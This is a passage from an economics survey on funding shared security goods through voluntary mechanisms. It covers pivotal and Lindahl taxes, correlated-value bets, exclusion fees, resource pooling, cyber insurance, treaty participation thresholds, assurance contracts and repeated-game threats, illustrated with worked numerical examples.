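Now suppose the group grows while the cost per head stays at 0.4. Values are still uniform between 0 and 1, and an agent that refuses still gets nothing. With a hundred agents, the values add up to about 50 and the good costs 40, so buying it is almost always efficient.

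| Agents | Cost of the good | Expected spending on it | Expected deficit | Share the agents pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 55% |
| 10 | 4 | 3.44 | 3.04 | 12% |
| 100 | 40 | 39.99 | 39.98 | 0.01% |

With a hundred agents, the designer pays nearly the full cost. An agent's report can change the decision only if the other 99 values total between 39 and 40, which happens about one time in 3,000. Otherwise the agent would get the same outcome by claiming a value of zero, so the scheme cannot charge it for telling the truth.

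For private goods, by contrast, Le and colleagues show that in a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers and uniformly distributed values, the total expected deficit approaches 1/4 as the number of traders grows. A buyer that understates its value may go without the good, even when everyone else's trade is unaffected. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, attribute the problem with public goods to the designer's inability to turn away one agent while accepting another.

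A designer without outside money has to buy the good less often. Agents will pay more if a low report might stop the purchase, but that threat is real only if the designer sometimes refuses to buy a good that is worth having. When values are uniform, the honest-reporting constraint means that an agent with value θ counts towards the budget as if its value were only 2θ − 1. This "virtual value" averages zero, and no scheme can collect more than about 2.3 on average from a hundred such agents, towards a cost of 40. To break even, the group could buy only when the average value was at least about 0.7, instead of 0.4, and the chance of that is far below one in a billion.

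Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove the general result for yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement. With independent values, and under mild conditions, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of agents rises. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows that a yes is efficient. Because the result holds for every bargaining procedure, they use it to argue against the Coase theorem.

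Their participation condition is lenient because a single refusal stops the project, so nobody can free-ride by refusing. But an agent can still free-ride by joining and claiming to value the project at nothing. A security scheme has this problem in addition to the problem of agents who stay out.

Rafael Rob had found the same effect in 1989 for a firm that wants to build a polluting plant. Each resident knows how much the plant would harm them and can veto it, so the firm has to compensate everyone. Kambhampati (2026) explains in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* that Rob's firm maximises profit, whereas Mailath and Postlewaite's result covers every scheme that balances its budget, whatever its designer wants.

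Both results assume known distributions of values. Kambhampati drops that assumption and studies a profit-making firm that guards against bad outcomes in order of severity. Agents have a high or a low value, honesty is a dominant strategy, and participation is ex post. If high values are 1, low values are 0 and the cost is 0.5 per head, the firm should produce the good whenever more than half the agents have high values. But with 90 high values among a hundred agents, the probability of production is below 0.1% by his bound. The firm produces with a substantial probability only when nearly everyone has a high value. The firm gives no weight to the agents' gains, so this result is weaker evidence about schemes that aim at efficiency.

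### When the cost grows slowly

The negative result depends on a cost that rises in proportion to the group's size. A warning system or a piece of shared software may cost about as much for a thousand users as for a hundred. Xi and Xie find that the threshold is a cost that grows with the square root of n, because the most a scheme can collect grows at that rate. If the cost grows faster, the probability of buying the good goes to zero. If it grows more slowly, a scheme can come close to efficiency and still cover its costs on average. They credit a 2003 paper by Hellwig with the fixed-cost case.

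Under this scheme, the group buys the good whenever the reported values add up to at least a threshold set slightly below their expected total. Each agent then pays the lowest value it could have reported without stopping the purchase. If the threshold is too low, nobody is pivotal and no money comes in, but if it is too high, the group misses too many worthwhile purchases. With n agents, the right margin below the expected total is of an order between √n and √(n log n). The designer needs to know only the average value, not the whole distribution.

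For uniform values and a good that costs 1 in total, a threshold of this kind can cover the cost while buying the good about 91% of the time with a hundred agents and about 99% of the time with ten thousand. In a group that large, each agent's share of the cost is tiny compared with its average value of 0.5, so buying the good is almost always efficient. The designer must still accept some risk of wrongly refusing it in order to raise the money.

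This result, too, assumes that an agent that refuses gets nothing.

### Betting on what the others will say

All these results assume independent values. In security, values are likely to be correlated, because a new kind of attack raises every firm's losses at once. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a designer can use this correlation to take away the agents' information rents.

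*The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) illustrates the method with two agents who each value a good at either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Suppose the good costs 0.9, so they should buy it if at least one has a high value. If the values are independent, a high-value agent that pretends to be low still gets the good half the time for nothing, so it will pay at most 0.5 on average. Each agent has a high value half the time, so together they pay at most 0.5 on average, which is less than the expected cost of 0.675.

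Now suppose each agent has a two-thirds chance of having the same value as the other. Neeman starts from an efficient Groves scheme that balances its budget on average but leaves a low-value agent with an expected loss of 0.167. He then adds a bet to offset this loss: each agent receives 0.9 if the other reports a low value and pays 1.3 if the other reports a high one. A low-value agent thinks the other is probably low too, so it expects to gain 0.167 from the bet. A high-value agent expects to lose 0.567, which equals its expected gain from the original scheme. Both types therefore expect to break even and are willing to join. Honesty is still a dominant strategy because an agent's own report doesn't affect its bet.

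The bets must grow as the correlation weakens. If the chance of matching values were 51% instead of 67%, the gap between winning and losing would have to be about 37 instead of 2.2 to keep the same expected gain and loss. Agents who dislike risk or cannot pay such sums would refuse. The bets also give agents a reason to collude, since each agent's winnings depend on what the other says.

Neeman's more basic objection is that the method works only if an agent's beliefs about the others reveal its own value for the good. Two firms may read the same threat reports and expect the same losses elsewhere, but one has excellent back-ups and so little to gain from a shared service. Both would take the same bets, so the bets can't reveal which firm values the service less. Neeman proves that if beliefs leave each agent's value uncertain in this way, and the cost of the good rises in proportion to the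 size of the group, the probability of buying it still goes to zero as the group grows, even when values are highly correlated.

His proof gives a bound on the probability that shrinks slowly, as n^(−1/12), so the group must become 4,096 times larger to halve the bound. For independent values, he cites rates of n^(−1/4) from Mailath and Postlewaite and n^(−1/2) from later work by Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky. The probability itself can fall far faster than these general bounds, as it does with uniform values.

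Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion for residents near a polluting plant. He requires that residents never pay anything, which rules out large losses, and still finds that large groups can reach the efficient decision if the budget only has to balance on average. The scheme that needs the least money compensates residents who report damage only if everyone reports it. A resident who has suffered no damage thinks that very unlikely and so has little to gain from a false claim.

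However, this compensation can be paid only when the plant does not run. Suppose each of a hundred residents would suffer damage of 0 or 1 from the plant, and the share who would suffer is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The plant would earn 50, so it should run if at most half of them would suffer. A resident with damage of 1 receives about 12.75 if all hundred report damage, which happens about 1% of the time, and nothing otherwise. In that case the plant does not run, and the fund owes 1,275. When the plant runs, the residents it harms receive nothing. The scheme satisfies interim participation, but a resident who could withdraw after seeing the reports would veto the plant. Pesendorfer also finds that if the budget must balance in every case, large groups still let the plant run with positive probability.

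Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, avoid bets because they consider them fragile. They require that honesty and participation remain good choices for each agent after everyone's information is known. The best scheme of this kind combines the agents' information into a score and compares it with two thresholds. The designer goes ahead with the project if the score is above the higher threshold, abandons it if the score is below the lower one, and decides at random if the score is between them. The scheme takes this form however the agents' information is correlated, but the score and thresholds depend on the correlation, and the scheme no longer guarantees efficiency.

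### Why a surplus is easier to fix than a deficit

If the group can compel membership, it does no harm that hardly anyone is pivotal. When the hundred agents with a cost of 0.4 per head share the cost equally, no agent gains much by lying, because its report almost never changes the decision. The pivotal taxes on top of the equal shares are almost always zero. Hellwig proves that the surplus from the Clarke scheme shrinks towards zero as the group grows, even when a common shock makes the right decision uncertain. With infinitely many agents, equal cost shares alone ensure that no agent gains by lying and that the decision is efficient. He sets participation constraints aside for these results. In the example, the 40% of agents with values below 0.4 would lose from the purchase and would refuse if they could.

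Any surplus left over in a small group can be returned to the agents if they are unsure how they will receive it. In Odahara's (2026) *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, the designer publishes several payment formulas before anyone reports, and an outside event that nobody can control or predict later selects one. The method assumes that each agent judges the list by the formula that is worst for that agent.

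It would work for the three firms considering a monitoring service, where firm 1 owed a pivotal tax of 2 and the others owed nothing. Under formula A, firm 1 pays 2 and the other two receive 1 each. Under formula B, nobody pays anything. Payments sum to zero under both formulas, so the designer keeps none of the money. Firm 1 fears formula A, under which it pays its original tax, and the others fear formula B, under which they get no refund, so every firm has the same incentives as before.

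The firms must remain unsure how likely each formula is. Odahara shows that if they learn the exact probabilities, the method works only for payment rules that already balance. The method also needs a scheme that runs no deficit to begin with, so it cannot help the two agents whose project is short by 1/6 on average. Odahara contrasts it with a 2019 paper by Guo, which uses uncertain payments to create the incentives for efficient decisions in the first place. Guo's result requires an agent's beliefs to determine its preferences, an assumption that Neeman disputes.

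## Tying membership to a benefit that outsiders do not get

A leaf that leaves the star's scheme loses almost nothing, so it will pay almost nothing to stay. Members can change this by keeping something else for themselves, such as threat reports, technical support or insurance. Suppose the reserved benefit is worth b_i to agent i, after deducting what it costs to supply. Agent i's cap then rises to

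t_i ≤ g_i(x̂^i) − g_i(x*) + b_i

The caps in the ten-agent star sum to −0.130, so an efficient scheme can keep every agent in without outside money if the reserved benefits are worth at least 0.130 in total.

If the designer can set the taxes freely, it doesn't matter who gets the benefit. If each leaf receives a benefit worth 0.0145, it will pay up to 0.0156, and nine such payments cover the 0.140 that the root needs to join. If the root receives the whole benefit, it will join for 0.010, which the leaves are already willing to pay.

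Under a fixed tax formula, the benefit must go to the agents that would otherwise leave. Each leaf pays a Lindahl tax of 0.046, so each needs a benefit worth 0.045 to stay, or 0.404 for all nine. A benefit for the root would not help, because the root is already 0.274 better off inside the Lindahl scheme than outside it.

In effect, the group sells a service for more than it costs to supply and gives the profit to the root. The profit needed per agent falls as the star grows, from 0.013 with ten agents to 0.004 with a hundred. But this profit depends on the group being the only supplier. If a leaf could buy the same service elsewhere for 0.005 more than it costs the group, b_i would be at most 0.005.

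The reserved benefit can also be part of the protection itself. If the root is a software supplier, it may be able to withhold some updates from customers who do not pay. When one leaf leaves, the root still invests 4.500. If the root withheld less than a fifth of this, so that only 3.67 units reached the departed leaf, that leaf's expected loss would be 0.0256 instead of 0.0111, and each leaf would pay the necessary 0.0156 to avoid that. However, this calculation ignores harm to others, and a customer without updates may pass malware on to paying members.

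### Charging for use

Providers can exclude people from some goods even though serving one more user costs nothing. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, gives cable television and database access as examples. Norman assumes private values and a cost that rises in proportion to group size. Under these conditions, large groups almost never buy a good if nobody can be excluded from it.

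In Norman's solution, the provider announces a fixed fee, and each agent says whether it will pay. If the fees cover the cost, the provider supplies the good and admits only those who pay. An agent does best by agreeing whenever the good is worth at least the fee to it, whatever the others do. If it pretends to value the good at less than the fee, it loses access.

A more elaborate scheme could do little better than a fixed fee in a large group, where one agent's payment hardly affects whether the good is provided. Norman proves that, as the group grows, the surplus per head under a fixed fee approaches the maximum that any voluntary, self-financing scheme can achieve. The fee may differ between types of customer if the provider can tell them apart.

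The good is provided only if a monopolist could cover its cost. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fee of p raises p(1 − p) per head, which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. As the group grows, the probability of provision goes to one if the cost per head is below 0.25 and to zero if it is above. Exclusion would therefore not have helped the hundred agents whose good cost 0.4 per head, even though it was worth 0.5 to them on average.

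With a cost of 0.2 per head, exclusion makes a large difference. These figures are for a very large group:

| Arrangement | Share of agents served | Surplus per head |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership, equal cost shares | 100% | 0.300 |
| Lowest fee that covers the cost (0.276) | 72% | 0.262 |
| Fee that maximises profit (0.5) | 50% | 0.175 |
| Voluntary membership, no exclusion | 0% | 0 |

The lowest workable fee shuts out 28% of the agents, although serving them would cost nothing. The provider cannot let them in free, because agents who value the benefit more would then claim to value it less. Norman points out that exclusion is pure waste unless membership must be voluntary and the scheme must fund itself without outside money.

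A smaller group needs a higher fee to allow for chance. With a hundred agents, a fee of 0.276 would cover the cost only about half the time, while a fee of 0.35 would cover it about 94% of the time.

A profit-making provider of an all-or-nothing good makes nearly the same decision about whether to supply it, but charges too much and turns away too many users. If the good comes in variable amounts, the provider generally supplies too little as well.

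In security, a fee of this kind could pay for a threat database or a shared monitoring service, but not for the benefit outsiders get when members clean their own machines, because nobody can withhold that benefit from them.

### Investing in one another's security

In the resource-pooling model of Khalili and colleagues, where agents help each other directly instead of paying taxes, agent i's payoff without pooling, leaving out a fixed initial loss, is

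a_i e_i + e_i Σ_j w_ij e_j − b_i e_i²

Here e_i is the agent's effort on its own security, w_ij measures how much it depends on agent j, and a higher payoff is better. With pooling, agent i can also spend effort e_ij on agent j's security, at a cost of b_j e_ij². If E_j is the total effort that all agents spend on agent j's security, agent i's payoff becomes

a_i E_i + E_i Σ_j w_ij E_j − Σ_j b_j e_ij²

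Such help might be discounts for customers or funding for open-source software. *Incentivizing Effort in Interdependent Security Games Using Resource Pooling* (Khalili, Zhang and Liu), an earlier version of the work, also gives the example of one firm training another firm's staff.

Each agent helps another until the next unit of help costs as much as it brings back to the helper:

2 b_j e_ij = w_ij E_i

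It applies the same rule to its own security:

2 b_i e_ii = a_i + Σ_j w_ij E_j

Adding up all the effort spent on agent i's security gives

2 b_i E_i = a_i + Σ_j (w_ij + w_ji) E_j

This is also the condition for the social optimum without pooling. The two conditions match because quadratic cost makes marginal cost proportional to effort, so the agents' separate efforts add up in the same way as their marginal benefits.

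The earlier paper has an example that shows how pooling compensates an agent whose effort mainly helps others. Agent 1 hardly depends on agent 2 (w_12 = 0.1), but agent 2 depends heavily on agent 1 (w_21 = 0.9), and every a and b is 1. The figures for pooling follow from the formulas above:

| | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unregulated equilibrium | 0.289 | 0.550 |
| Optimum without pooling or taxes | 0.100 | 0.900 |
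| Pooling | 0.795 | 0.795 |

Agent 1 would reject the optimum without compensation from agent 2. Under pooling, agent 2 provides that compensation as effort instead of money, supplying 0.45 of the 1 unit of effort spent on agent 1's security.

Khalili and colleagues compare pooling with tax schemes such as the pivotal and Lindahl mechanisms, and give an example in which no tax scheme can work. It has thirty agents, each depending on every other with a weight of 1, and sets a = 1 and b = 30. At the optimum without pooling, each agent has a payoff of 0.25 before taxes, but would get 0.73 if it were the only one to leave. The caps on the tax each agent would accept sum to −14.5.

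Their formulas also give the payoffs under pooling:

| Situation | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|
| Unregulated equilibrium | 0.03 |
| In the tax scheme, before taxes | 0.25 |
| Leaves the tax scheme alone | 0.73 |
| In the pool | 5.69 |
| Leaves the pool alone and gets no help | 0.73 |
| Stops helping others but still accepts help | 2.69 |

In this example, pooling makes staying far better but leaving no worse, since an agent gets 0.73 whether it leaves the tax scheme or the pool. Each agent's security receives 0.5 units of effort in both schemes, but sharing the work cuts each agent's cost from 7.50 to 2.06. This saving would vanish if all the helpers hired the same consultant and the cost depended on the consultant's total effort. The example is also extreme, since effort costs only just enough to stop agents from investing without limit.

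The participation theorem covers both ways of leaving in the table. In the stricter version, the other agents may go on helping an agent that no longer helps them, so the result holds without shutting anyone out. It depends on efforts being complements, meaning that one agent's effort makes the others' efforts more valuable. When an agent stops helping, the others have less reason to invest, so they cut back too, and the agent is worse off. In the star, efforts are substitutes, so an agent that could commit to investing nothing might gain, because others would invest more to make up for it.

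Pooling still leaves some free riding because each helper considers only its own return. Pooling also raises the social optimum. Suppose two agents depend on each other with a weight of 0.25, and every a and b is 1. In equilibrium, each agent's security receives 0.67 units of effort and each agent's payoff is 0.43. If they chose their efforts together, each agent's security would receive 2 units and each payoff would be 1.

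Firms are more likely to pool with partners than with a whole network. Khalili and colleagues prove that pooling within smaller communities still raises every agent's payoff above the unregulated level, and that merging two communities raises payoffs further. They simulated ten agents in five closely linked pairs. With five communities, one for each pair, the total payoff was above the optimum without pooling, but with six or more it was below. They took the communities as fixed and did not study which ones agents would choose to join.

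### Insurance among users of a common platform

Insurance has mostly been a weak incentive in practice, though it seems a natural benefit to reserve for members because an insurer can refuse cover and reward clients for better security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) finds that most policies encourage firms to manage the consequences of an attack more than to prevent one, and that many small and medium-sized firms have no cover. Contracts increasingly include prevention requirements and security services, according to *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025). But a firm with cover has less to lose from an attack, and in most of the models that *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) surveys, insurance gives firms no extra reason to protect themselves.

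Vakilinia and Sengupta, in *A Coalitional Cyber-Insurance Framework for a Common Platform*, propose that organisations using the same software insure each other. Each member states how much it is willing to pledge, and the smallest of these amounts becomes everyone's pledge. When attackers exploit a new flaw in the software, every member that escaped pays its pledge and the victims share the money equally, so the payments always balance. To claim, a victim must show how the attack worked, which lets the other members repair their systems.

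Suppose ten members each pledge 1. A single victim receives 9, but two victims receive only 4 each, so the first victim has a good reason to warn the others quickly. But the pool also weakens each member's reason to avoid being the first victim. A member receives 9 if it is the only victim and pays 1 if another member is, so the pool narrows the difference between being attacked and escaping by 10.

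Vakilinia and Sengupta calculate that identical members can each expect to gain money from the pool. This cannot be right, because the payments sum to zero. Their calculation gives a member the same chance of being the only victim as of being one of nine. In a group of ten where every number of victims is equally likely, a member is nine times as likely to be one of nine victims as to be the only one. Members can still gain from lower risk and earlier warnings, which are the reserved benefits and must be large enough to keep each member in.

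In Vakilinia and Sengupta's second design, members buy the cover they want, and outside investors can back it in return for a share of the premiums. They acknowledge that an organisation indifferent to risk would have no reason to take part. Their third design is a joint policy from a commercial insurer, which spreads the insurer's administrative costs over the group. To preserve members' incentives to invest and share information, Vakilinia and Sengupta suggest partial cover, rewards for finding flaws, and a fixed bonus that the victims of an attack divide between them.

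### An insurer that measures security

Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu (2018), in *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies*, study a single profit-seeking insurer that assesses each client's security before setting the premium, a step they call pre-screening. The premium falls as the assessed security rises. The policy covers a share of the client's losses, and clients are free to refuse it.

In their model, insurance never improves security when there is only one client. The insurer can't profit from a client that is indifferent to risk, and a client that dislikes risk buys insurance but then invests no more in security than before, however accurate the assessment is.

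The insurer can profit from two firms that protect each other, even if neither dislikes risk. It requires each firm to invest more and promises in return that the other will do the same, which Khalili and colleagues describe as selling commitment. They prove that both firms then invest the socially optimal amounts and that the insurer's profit is at least as large as the whole gain from moving to the optimum.

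An example shows where the extra profit comes from. Suppose firm i's expected loss is exp(−(e_i + 0.5e_j)), where e_i and e_j are the two firms' investments, and each unit of investment costs 0.1. Their model gives these results:

| Situation | Firm's investment | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No insurer | 1.535 | 0.254 |
| Both insured, before the insurer's profit | 1.805 | 0.247 |
| Both insured, after the insurer's profit | 1.805 | 0.273 |
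| Refuses while the other firm is insured | 1.727 | 0.273 |

If one firm refuses, the insurer offers the other a contract with partial cover, under which that firm invests only 1.151. The firm that refused has to make up for this, so its cost rises to 0.273. The insurer can therefore charge each firm enough to bring its cost inside the scheme up to 0.273. The insurer's total profit is 0.051, four times the 0.013 that the two firms save by moving to the optimum.

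The scheme is efficient and needs no outside money, and neither firm gains by leaving on its own. Yet both firms are worse off than if the insurer did not exist, so the scheme fails individual rationality. Both would do better if both refused to join. Joint refusal is also an equilibrium, because a firm that joins alone gets a contract that leaves it no better off than having no insurance.

If the firms dislike risk, the insurer also earns money by taking risk from them, but the insurance removes part of their reason to invest. Khalili and colleagues find that total investment falls if the assessments contain no information, but rises under certain conditions if they are perfect. For two similar firms, these conditions limit how much of each firm's reason to invest can come from its dislike of uncertain losses. That share must be below a third if a unit of investment protects the other firm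 half as much as the firm that makes it.

The result for two firms, where one firm's refusal leaves the other with no client to protect, does not carry over to the star. If one of the nine leaves refuses, the root still has eight others to protect, and the insurer earns most by having the root invest 4.500 for them. The leaf that refuses loses only 0.0011, as before, and the caps still sum to −0.130.

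An insurer could cover this shortfall from premiums if its clients disliked risk enough to pay at least 0.130 in total above the cost of their cover, and if leaves that dropped out could not buy similar cover from a competitor. Khalili and colleagues note that earlier studies in which a welfare-maximising insurer improved security assumed that everyone had to buy insurance.

### A fee for arranging cooperation between AI laboratories

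Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes reserving a broker's services for AI laboratories that pay a fee. The broker would help pairs of laboratories share computing power, data and research results. The fee would equal the expected harm from the resulting speed-up in AI development, and the broker would spend it on safety research. Two laboratories with values V_i and V_j gain (k − 1)(V_i + V_j) from cooperating, where k is greater than 1. They take part if the fee is lower than both this gain and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. Kapelko assumes that direct deals are expensive and that the gain far exceeds any reasonable fee. But in Kapelko's formula the fee is also proportional to k − 1, so whether the gain exceeds the fee depends on the laboratories' combined value relative to the damage an unsafe system could do, not on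 how productive their cooperation is. If the potential damage is large enough, they refuse the deal and the broker raises no money for safety research. Kapelko also regards it as essential that this research does not itself speed up the race.

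## Using time and commitment to keep members in

Members can also make an agent lose more by leaving, without reserving a benefit. They can agree beforehand to end the scheme if anyone leaves, or they can invest less in later periods after a departure. Members lose nothing from such a threat while everyone stays, but it keeps agents in only if they believe that the others would carry it out.

### When one refusal ends the scheme

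If the ten agents sign a contract that lapses when any of them refuses or leaves, voluntary participation becomes the same condition as individual rationality. In the star, each leaf's cap then rises from 0.0011 to 0.090, and the sum of the caps rises from −0.130 to +0.670.

The Lindahl scheme now keeps every agent in without any change to its taxes, since all of them are better off than in the root-only equilibrium. The pivotal mechanism's deficit, however, grows from 0.805 to 6.03. Each agent can now end the whole scheme by leaving, so the mechanism pays each one for everything the other nine would lose. The root still receives 0.81, but each leaf now receives 0.58 instead of paying a small tax. An agent could also use this power to hold out for a better deal when the group negotiates the taxes.

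The contract's weakness is that, if a leaf left, the other nine would do better to sign a new contract without it than to disband. The leaf would also prefer this to their disbanding, so nobody would object.

The threat of disbanding does not have to be certain. If a leaf believes the others would disband with probability q, its cap is 0.0011 + 0.0889q. The nine leaves' caps together cover the root's 0.140 once q reaches 0.16. A designer who knows the agents' costs can therefore set taxes that work even if the leaves believe the chance of collapse is only one in six. The higher Lindahl taxes work only if q is at least 0.51.

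A contract can also require fewer signatures. The table assumes that such a contract takes effect only if the root and a set number of leaves sign, and that those leaves equally split the smallest payment the root will accept.

| Leaves that must sign | Root invests | Total cost | Share of possible saving | Cost of a leaf that signs | Cost of a leaf that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.996 | 0.800 | 64% | 0.069 | 0.050 |
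| 2 | 3.401 | 0.673 | 83% | 0.055 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 3.912 | 0.591 | 95% | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 4.605 | 0.561 | 100% | 0.026 | – |

A group of the root and four leaves gets most of the benefit of full membership. The five leaves that stay out bear half the cost of those that sign, which may cause resentment. The threat is still doubtful, because if one of the four withdrew, the root and the other three would do better to continue.

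Renegotiation can raise participation as well as undermine it. Shinohara (2007), in *Coalition-proof Equilibria in a Voluntary Participation Game*, studies agents who can coordinate their decisions to join. In an example with three identical agents, with payoffs scaled for simplicity, each member of a group of p gets p and each outsider gets 2p. Groups of one or two can be an equilibrium, but agents who can communicate settle on two. The third agent stays out because it gets 4 as an outsider and would get only 3 as a member.

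### Thresholds in environmental treaties

Almost all international environmental treaties need a minimum number of ratifications before they take effect, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) gives several examples. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting substances. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 parties and also set a threshold of 55% of 1990 emissions. The convention protecting the north-east Atlantic needed all 13 parties concerned.

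These clauses protect a country that ratifies early, since it has no obligations until enough others have joined. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes them as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. But they do not necessarily end the treaty if a member later leaves. To deter exit as well, the treaty needs a lapse clause or some other penalty.

A threshold can also give one country a great deal of bargaining power. Shinohara (2007), in *The Possibility of Efficient Provision of a Public Good in Voluntary Participation*, notes that the Kyoto Protocol could not take effect without Russia, and that the European Union negotiated with Russia to persuade it to ratify.

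Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, examines when countries would really carry out a threat to stop cooperating. In the simplest version of his model, each of N identical countries can cooperate at a cost of c, which gives a benefit of b to every country, including itself. Since c is larger than b, no country cooperates on its own account. If all but one cooperate, each of those N − 1 countries gets b(N − 1) − c, and if they all stop, each gets zero. They are therefore willing to stop only if

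N ≤ 1 + c/b

With b = 1 and c = 50, the threat is credible in groups of up to 51 countries. If 200 countries cooperated, each would gain 150, but if one left, the remaining 199 would each have to give up 149 to punish it. If c were 199.5, the remaining 199 would carry out the threat, but each country would gain only 0.5 from full cooperation. Barrett concludes that such threats can keep all the world's countries in a treaty only when the total gains are small.

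His model assumes identical countries and considers only full cooperation, so it does not rule out useful agreements among some countries. It also does not rule out penalties that would harm the members less. Barrett points out that the Montreal Protocol restricts trade between parties and non-parties, whereas the Kyoto Protocol has no comparable way to deter free riding. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol.

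A shorter agreement may be a more credible response to exit. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* studies countries that invest in green technology but cannot write those investments into a treaty. A country that invests before the next negotiation weakens its bargaining position, so short treaties discourage investment. Long treaties avoid this problem, but only large coalitions choose them. A country may therefore join because the others would choose a short treaty without it. This threat is credible because the short treaty would then be in the others' own interest. Under certain conditions, the outcome is fully efficient.

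### What groups do when they choose the threshold

McEvoy and colleagues tested membership thresholds with 72 subjects in groups of six. Each player had one unit, which was worth 10 if kept and, in the basic version, paid 4.5 to every player if contributed. All six units were productive in some groups, while in others units beyond the third paid nothing, so three contributors were enough. Each round, the players voted on how many had to join and then decided whether to join themselves. If too few joined, nobody contributed.

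| | All six contributions productive | Only three productive |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the group chose the efficient threshold | 72% | 49% |
| Success rate after choosing it | 95% | 47% |
| Rounds in which any coalition formed | 85% | 48% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

In three experiments with similar incentives but no such threshold, groups earned between 22% and 60.5% of the maximum.

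When three contributors were enough, players often blocked a coalition that would have benefited them. In the basic version, each member of a three-player coalition earned 13.5 and each outsider earned 23.5, while everyone earned 10 if no coalition formed. A player who blocked the coalition gave up 3.5 to prevent outsiders from earning 10 more than members. Coalitions failed to form 31 times after a group chose a threshold of three, and 18 of those failures were caused by players who had voted for that threshold. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality, which also led some groups to require all six players when three would do.

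The computer enforced the threshold, so the experiment did not test whether groups would carry out the threat themselves. With a threshold of six, they would have had good reason not to, because if one player refused, the other five could earn 22.5 each by contributing anyway, instead of 10. A threshold of three needs no enforcement, because two remaining players would earn only 9 each by contributing. Subjects did best with the threshold of six, which depended most on the computer's enforcement.

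### Refunds and bonuses

An assurance contract applies the same idea to a fundraising drive. Each agent pledges money towards a project, and the organiser returns the pledges if they do not reach the target. In the earlier example, three firms each value a monitoring service at 6 and it costs 10. Suppose the organiser asks each firm for 3.33 and buys the service only if all three pledge. A firm that pledges gains 2.67 if the drive succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. But a firm that expects another to refuse has no reason to pledge, so the drive can still fail.

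In 1998 Alexander Tabarrok proposed that, if the drive fails, the organiser pay a bonus to those who pledged. With a bonus of 0.10, a firm that pledges gets 2.67 if the other two also pledge and 0.10 otherwise, while a firm that does not pledge gets nothing. Pledging is the best choice whatever the others do, so all three firms pledge and the organiser never has to pay the bonus.

Robertas Zubrickas published a version in 2014 in which agents choose how much to pledge and, if the drive fails, receive a bonus of r for each unit pledged. If the drive is about to fall short, each firm wants to pledge more to increase its bonus, so failure cannot be an equilibrium. If pledges just reach the target, a firm that has pledged g gets 6 − g, but by pledging slightly less it could make the drive fail and collect about rg. It therefore pledges at most 6/(1 + r). The three firms can still raise 10 as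 long as r is no more than 0.8. At r = 0.8, the only possible result is an equal split of the cost.

If the firms' values are private, the organiser may set the target or the bonus too high and have to pay out. The contract also depends on the organiser refusing to accept fewer pledges. If one firm refused to pledge and the other two then bought the service for 5 each, the firm that refused would gain 6, which a bonus of 0.10 does not offset.

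This problem disappears if the project cannot go ahead without every agent that pledges. However, Shinohara's second paper finds that even a good that comes in two units is harder to provide efficiently than a single yes-or-no project. When agents are identical, the range of preferences for which enough of them will join narrows as the efficient amount requires more of them.

### Threats in repeated play

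If a scheme runs for many periods, members can respond to a departure by playing a worse equilibrium from then on. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to a cost in the next period relative to the same cost now. A patient agent has a δ close to 1.

Suppose a leaf in the star owes a tax of t in each period. If it withholds the tax after the root has invested, its cost in that period is 0.010. From the next period on, everyone plays the root-only equilibrium, in which the leaf's cost is 0.100. The leaf keeps paying if

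0.010 + t ≤ (1 − δ) × 0.010 + δ × 0.100

which simplifies to

δ ≥ t/0.090

δ must be at least 0.17 for the smallest tax that can pay the root, 0.0156, and at least 0.51 for the Lindahl tax of 0.046. Neither threshold requires much patience, so a temporary punishment may be enough. At δ = 0.95, the others could deter the leaf from withholding the smaller tax by suspending the scheme for four periods and then resuming without the leaf. The Lindahl tax would need a suspension of 15 periods.

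The same calculation for Barrett's countries gives

δ ≥ (c − b)/(b(N − 1))

With 200 countries, b = 1 and c = 50, a δ of 0.25 is enough to sustain cooperation. More generally, folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in groups of any size. Barrett objects that the players would renegotiate rather than carry out a punishment that also hurts them. In the star, the other nine agents lose 0.58 in every period of a suspension. Letting a defector make amends by cooperating alone for a time doesn't help much, because the other 199 countries would each get 1 during that phase, compared with 150 if they forgave the defector at once.

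A threat is more credible if the members gain by carrying it out. In the earlier example of three agents that depend mainly on each other, each has a cost of 0.098 at the optimum. If one leaves and the other two stop investing, the leaver has to protect itself and its cost rises to 0.330, while the other two benefit from its investment and their costs fall to 0.010 each. The two would not want to renegotiate, and the threat keeps an agent in if δ is at least 0.19. But the leaver also prefers an equilibrium in which the others do all the investing, and if each side waits for the other to invest, everyone is unprotected in the meantime.

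### When nobody notices a departure

All these conditions assume that the members find out at once. Suppose instead that they notice a missing contribution with probability m in each period, and that the leaf goes on withholding until they do. The leaf then pays only if

t ≤ 0.090 × δm/(1 − δ + δm)

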